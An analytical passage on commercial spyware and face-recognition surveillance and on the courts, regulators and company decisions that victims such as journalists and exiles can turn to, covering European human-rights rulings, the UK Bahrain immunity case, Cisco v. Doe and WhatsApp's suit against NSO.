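With 20 customers the chance is 33%, and with 100 it is 87%. The 2% figure is invented, but each new sale, including a competitor's, does add to the supplier's own exposure. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds about nuclear allies for roughly this reason.

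A powerful supplier has easier ways to protect itself than restricting supply, however. Israel's ban on using Pegasus against American phone numbers, for example, reduced the danger to Washington without reducing sales elsewhere. More secure phones for officials would have a similar effect. The remaining victims would be exiles, journalists and the officials of weaker states, whose governments have less influence over the sellers. Rules prompted by attacks on officials will protect other people only if they cover everyone, rather than a list of forbidden numbers.

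Better detection would help, because governments can't object to attacks they don't discover. If phone makers and laboratories could regularly trace infections to a particular customer, a supplier state would know which sale had harmed it and could demand that the seller cut off that customer. Such tracing would also help journalists and exiles, even if no government intended it to.

Governments can also exert pressure as buyers. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, a paper from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that restraint should begin with government buyers. If the code's 27 supporters refused to buy from any company that also sold to abusive governments, an Israeli firm would have to choose between the two groups of customers, even though Israel had not joined the code. Like the listing of Sandvine, this would work only on companies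 that want Western customers.

Cameras are unlikely to lead to a similar change, because a supplier worried about hacked feeds can make the cameras more secure, which also makes them more attractive to buyers. The supplier has no reason of its own to sell fewer unless the recipient's police use them against the supplier's own citizens or companies.

Governments and developers already fear that language models will be used for cyberattacks, and measures against this could also restrict surveillance. A developer that checks its customers' identities to keep out hackers may also find a contractor for a foreign security service. Whether the developer then closes the account depends on its rules about surveillance, and even if it does, the contractor can still download another model.

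## What protection individuals have

Keeping spyware off officials' phones does not protect a journalist whose own government has bought it. Suppose she writes about police corruption, and the police use a foreign company's software to read her messages. A partner country's intelligence service also sends them copies of her emails. Courts in her country won't hear complaints against the security services, and she has no vote in the countries that helped. To get a remedy abroad, she has to discover the surveillance, find a court with power over the case, overcome any immunity and prove who was responsible.

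Few people get through every stage. With invented figures, suppose one target in ten finds out, half of those can reach a court that will hear them, and half of that group can prove their case. The share who win is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

or one in forty. Perfect evidence would double that share, but warning every target would multiply it by ten.

### Finding out

Leaks can reveal surveillance without any government's agreement, but people cannot rely on them. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in Britain, allege that Bahrain's agents hacked their computers with spyware from about September 2011. They say they found out nearly three years later, when WikiLeaks or the group Bahrain Watch, or both, published information about the spyware, according to the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Edward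 Snowden's leaks also prompted campaigners and journalists to bring the main European case on British surveillance.

Technology companies can warn people targeted by spyware. WhatsApp contacted the roughly 1,400 users it believed NSO's spyware had targeted in 2019. Since 2021, Apple has warned iPhone users in more than 150 countries of suspected spyware attacks. After a warning, a journalist can replace her phone or have a laboratory examine it. But Apple doesn't name the attacker, so she may never learn which government was responsible. Companies can also warn only about attacks they detect. Nobody tells her when a street camera recognises her or a foreign border agency searches for her fingerprints.

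### British surveillance of people abroad

If the service that intercepted her emails is British, the journalist may be able to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but unanimously found that Britain's system violated the right to privacy. According to the Court's summary, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception, applications for warrants did not list the categories of search terms, and searches for a particular person's email address did not need prior approval.

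In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the court was more lenient about intelligence that Britain requests from other governments. It found, by 12 votes to 5, that clear rules and adequate supervision prevented the agencies from using such requests to evade British law. Four of the five dissenting judges wrote that this was their only disagreement with the judgment. The ruling therefore left intelligence sharing between partners largely unchanged.

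The litigation did make the exchange less secret. A British tribunal had found that the arrangements for receiving American intercepts were unlawful until the government disclosed more about its internal rules during the case, and lawful after that. The European judgment on interception also had limited effect, because it concerned a law from 2000 that Parliament had already replaced. In 2023 Britain amended the newer law to require independent approval for searches aimed at confidential journalistic material.

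The 2021 judgment did not settle whether someone outside Britain could complain. Privacy International had encouraged people around the world to apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British intelligence agencies. More than 600 did, and fewer than half of them lived in Britain. The tribunal considered ten applications first, including those of Joshua Wieder, an IT professional in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian privacy researcher in Berlin.

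Applicants to the tribunal had to show that their personal situation put them at risk of being spied on, but not that anyone had actually spied on them. Wieder and Guarnieri met this test because of their work on security and intelligence, but four people who had sent only the campaign's standard form did not. The tribunal then dismissed Wieder and Guarnieri's human rights claims because the two men lived abroad.

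In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the British government argued that an interference with privacy happens where the person is. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument. It compared interception to a house search, which takes place where the house is, even if the owner is abroad. As far as the court knew, British agencies had intercepted and searched messages in Britain, so Britain had to answer for it. The government accepted that the system had the defects found in 2021. Wieder and Guarnieri sought no damages, and they dropped their complaint about intelligence from partners because of the 2021 ruling.

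The journalist can therefore bring a human rights complaint against Britain even if she has never been there. She may still not learn whether anyone read her emails. The tribunal told Guarnieri only that it had made no determination in his favour, which could mean either that no British agency had watched him or that one had done so lawfully.

American constitutional law gives a foreigner abroad much less protection. A US appeals court, in a ruling that the European judgment quotes, reasoned that surveillance takes place where the person is, regardless of where the equipment is. On that view, she gains no constitutional protection just because the US government intercepts her emails inside the United States.

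### Proving the use of face recognition

The target of a camera network usually has nothing to examine for evidence, whereas spyware may leave traces on a phone. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of his demonstration online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his protest.

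In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to keep a record that he could see. The judges inferred that they had used it from the circumstances, including how the police had identified him and the government's failure to clearly deny it. This approach makes it possible to challenge the use of face recognition when the state holds all the evidence.

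Russia had already left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. The ruling is more useful to protesters in the 46 countries that still belong, where national courts can apply it to their own police. It doesn't help anyone sue the foreign company or government that supplied the cameras.

### Suing a foreign government in Britain

If the journalist moves to London and her government hacks her laptop there, she can try to sue that government. State immunity usually prevents one country's courts from hearing claims against another country's government, but Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 makes an exception when something a foreign state does, or fails to do, in Britain kills or injures someone or damages their property.

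Shehabi and Mohammed say that discovering the surveillance caused them psychiatric harm. Their law firm, Leigh Day (2026), identifies the software as the German-made FinFisher. Bahrain denies the hacking, as Reuters reported in *Bahrain loses bid to block dissidents’ spyware lawsuit in UK*, and argued that in any case its agents had acted outside Britain.

The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2026 by three to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, even if the hacker is abroad, and compared it to causing an explosion with a remote-controlled drone. A 1972 European convention lifts immunity only if the person responsible was present in the country, but the majority concluded that Parliament had deliberately left this condition out of the British law.

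Lord Leggatt, one of the two dissenting judges, answered that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and only the effects occur in Britain. He found no example of a country that had denied immunity for such acts when the agent was abroad, and thought the ruling put Britain in breach of international law. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) calls the decision controversial. In 2017 a US appeals court reached the opposite result under American law, dismissing a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with the same spyware. The court's reason was that part of the wrong had happened abroad.

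Whether a victim can sue often depends on where a court thinks remote surveillance takes place.

| Ruling or opinion | Where surveillance takes place | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Wieder and Guarnieri* | Where an agency intercepts and searches the messages | People abroad can complain about Britain |
| US appeals court on intercepted emails | Where the person is | Foreigners abroad have little or no constitutional protection |
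| Majority in the Bahrain case | Where the hacked computer is | Exiles in Britain can sue if they suffered injury |
| Lord Leggatt's dissent | Where the hacker is | Bahrain would keep its immunity |

These judges were interpreting different laws, so their answers don't strictly contradict each other. But a government can hack from one country, route the data through a second and watch someone in a third, and each country's courts may treat the surveillance as another country's responsibility.

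The Bahrain ruling settled only the question of immunity. The judges assumed the allegations were true, and the two men still have to prove them, almost fifteen years after the alleged hacking began. The exception to immunity also requires personal injury or property damage. A journalist who lost her sources and privacy but stayed healthy would struggle to use it, and one who never left her country could not use it at all.

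Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident exiled in Britain, won a case against Saudi Arabia after alleging that it had infected his phone with Pegasus and arranged a physical attack on him. Lawfare reports that the High Court allowed his claim to proceed and ruled for him in 2026 without a full trial, after Saudi Arabia stopped defending the case. It was the first successful judgment in Britain against a foreign state for using spyware on a member of civil society. Collecting money from a foreign state can still be difficult, because British law protects most state property from seizure unless the state uses it commercially.

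Governments share an interest in immunity because any state that hacks computers abroad, as Britain's intelligence agencies do, could face similar suits elsewhere. The judges did not need permission from the British or Bahraini government to rule against Bahrain, but Parliament could change the law if ministers decided that the risk to British agencies was too great.

### Suing the supplier

An American lawsuit tested whether victims of repression in China could hold a supplier liable. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco Systems, an American maker of network equipment, in 2011. They alleged that engineers in California had helped design the Golden Shield, a Chinese surveillance system, knowing that officials would use it to find and torture believers. They also alleged that Cisco had promised in its marketing materials in China to support the campaign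 against Falun Gong.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, the plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets American courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. The US Supreme Court rejected their claims on 23 June 2026. Six of the nine judges held that the statute does not let courts create new rights to sue over such violations, including for helping someone else commit them. Eight agreed that a separate law against torture does not cover those who assist the torturer.

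The majority reasoned that only Congress should create such rights, because these suits affect foreign policy. The US government had sided with Cisco. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, pointed out that the administration and Congress had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China was not a defendant and had not objected to the case. She argued that courts should weigh foreign policy concerns case by case. Her argument is persuasive here, because Beijing would probably have learned nothing new about Washington's views from a damages claim against a Californian company.

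No court decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling also gives companies less reason to settle. Few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the statute, but many had obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars. David Scheffer, who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticises the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. The title overstates the ruling's effect, because export controls still apply, although only the government can enforce them. Prosecutors in some countries can still act, as the Athens conviction of Intellexa's founder shows.

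WhatsApp had more success against NSO, partly because it was claiming an injury of its own. It sued in 2019, alleging that NSO had misused WhatsApp's servers to attack users. NSO argued that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments, but a US appeals court refused to extend state immunity to a private company. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press thought the ruling might help other victims. If the court had accepted NSO's argument, any spyware company that sold only to governments could have claimed those governments' immunity.

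WhatsApp had other advantages over the journalist. It controlled the servers, knew about the attack and could pay for years of litigation. The trial court found NSO liable in 2024. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and reduced the jury's punitive damages award from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

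The final judgment awarded WhatsApp $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025), or about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 users targeted. The users get none of it. The ban on targeting WhatsApp could matter more. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, NSO had told the judge that such an order could force it out of business. In December 2025 the judge refused to suspend the order while NSO appealed. NSO is challenging the findings on liability and damages as well as the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

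WhatsApp (2026) announced in June that it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt for continuing to target its users. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts with features the company associated with NSO. Judge Hamilton refused in October because WhatsApp had not given enough detail to prove the connection (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp feared that explaining how it had found the accounts would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 because of a similar risk.

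Victims often depend on a company's or laboratory's detection methods to prove an attack. Courts can restrict who sees this evidence, but if the methods leak, later targets become harder to protect. A judge who orders a company to stop using a service therefore also needs a way to check that it has stopped without exposing those methods.

### Regulators, parliaments and company refusals

A data protection authority can investigate even when no victim can afford to sue. Britain's authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects images of faces from the internet for a face recognition database. Clearview first won an appeal because its customers were foreign police and security bodies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the law's reach. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal largely sided with the authority on whether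 it had the power to act, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. The decision makes it harder for a private company to avoid data protection law on the grounds that its customers are governments, although collecting a fine from a company based abroad may be difficult.

Such authorities work best against companies. They can act without permission from the governments that buy a company's product, but national security exemptions often prevent them from acting against the agencies that use it.

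When an agreement needs a parliament's consent, the parliament can force changes before anyone shares data under it. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement that gave American counter-terrorism officials access to bank transfer records from SWIFT. Five months later it approved a revised agreement with more supervision. In 2017, after the Parliament asked for an opinion, the EU's highest court found that a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data violated fundamental rights, so negotiators had to start again. The Parliament still has to vote on the biometric agreement with the United States. But parliaments can block only agreements that governments submit for approval, which excludes most intelligence arrangements and China's unpublished police minutes.

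Companies can also refuse to supply technology for surveillance, and IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced limits of this kind. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit. It did not need Israel's consent, but it acted only after newspapers reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

AI developers can close the accounts of users who break their rules, but Mali's surveillance platform ran on other models after Anthropic banned the consultant building it. Like export controls, these bans protect people only if the alternatives are worse or slow to arrive. A company can also change its rules more easily than a parliament can change a law, and the people under surveillance have no say in the decision.

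### Whether courts can judge security needs

Governments object that judges see one complaint at a time, know little about the threats a country faces and don't answer to voters if an attack succeeds. Publishing evidence could expose informants or methods. The European court partly accepted this objection in 2021, when it gave states wide discretion to decide what kind of surveillance they need for national security.

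The Strasbourg court could still rule against Britain because it examined how officials authorised searches, not whether a particular person was dangerous. It could require an independent body to approve a search for someone's email address without assessing the threat that person posed. The British judges in the Bahrain case also didn't have to assess Bahrain's security needs to decide what counts as an act in Britain.

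Judges can also examine secret evidence without publishing it. In the case that led to *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that British agencies had kept one organisation's communications for too long and had failed to follow their own procedure when selecting another's emails for examination. Ordinary litigants could not have discovered either breach. But this method works only if the agencies show the judges everything relevant, and complainants have to trust a decision based on evidence they cannot see.

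A British court can't search the files of a foreign security service. Bahrain can refuse to produce evidence about the alleged hacking, but the judge can draw conclusions from that refusal, as the European Court of Human Rights did when Russia would not explain how its police had identified Glukhin.
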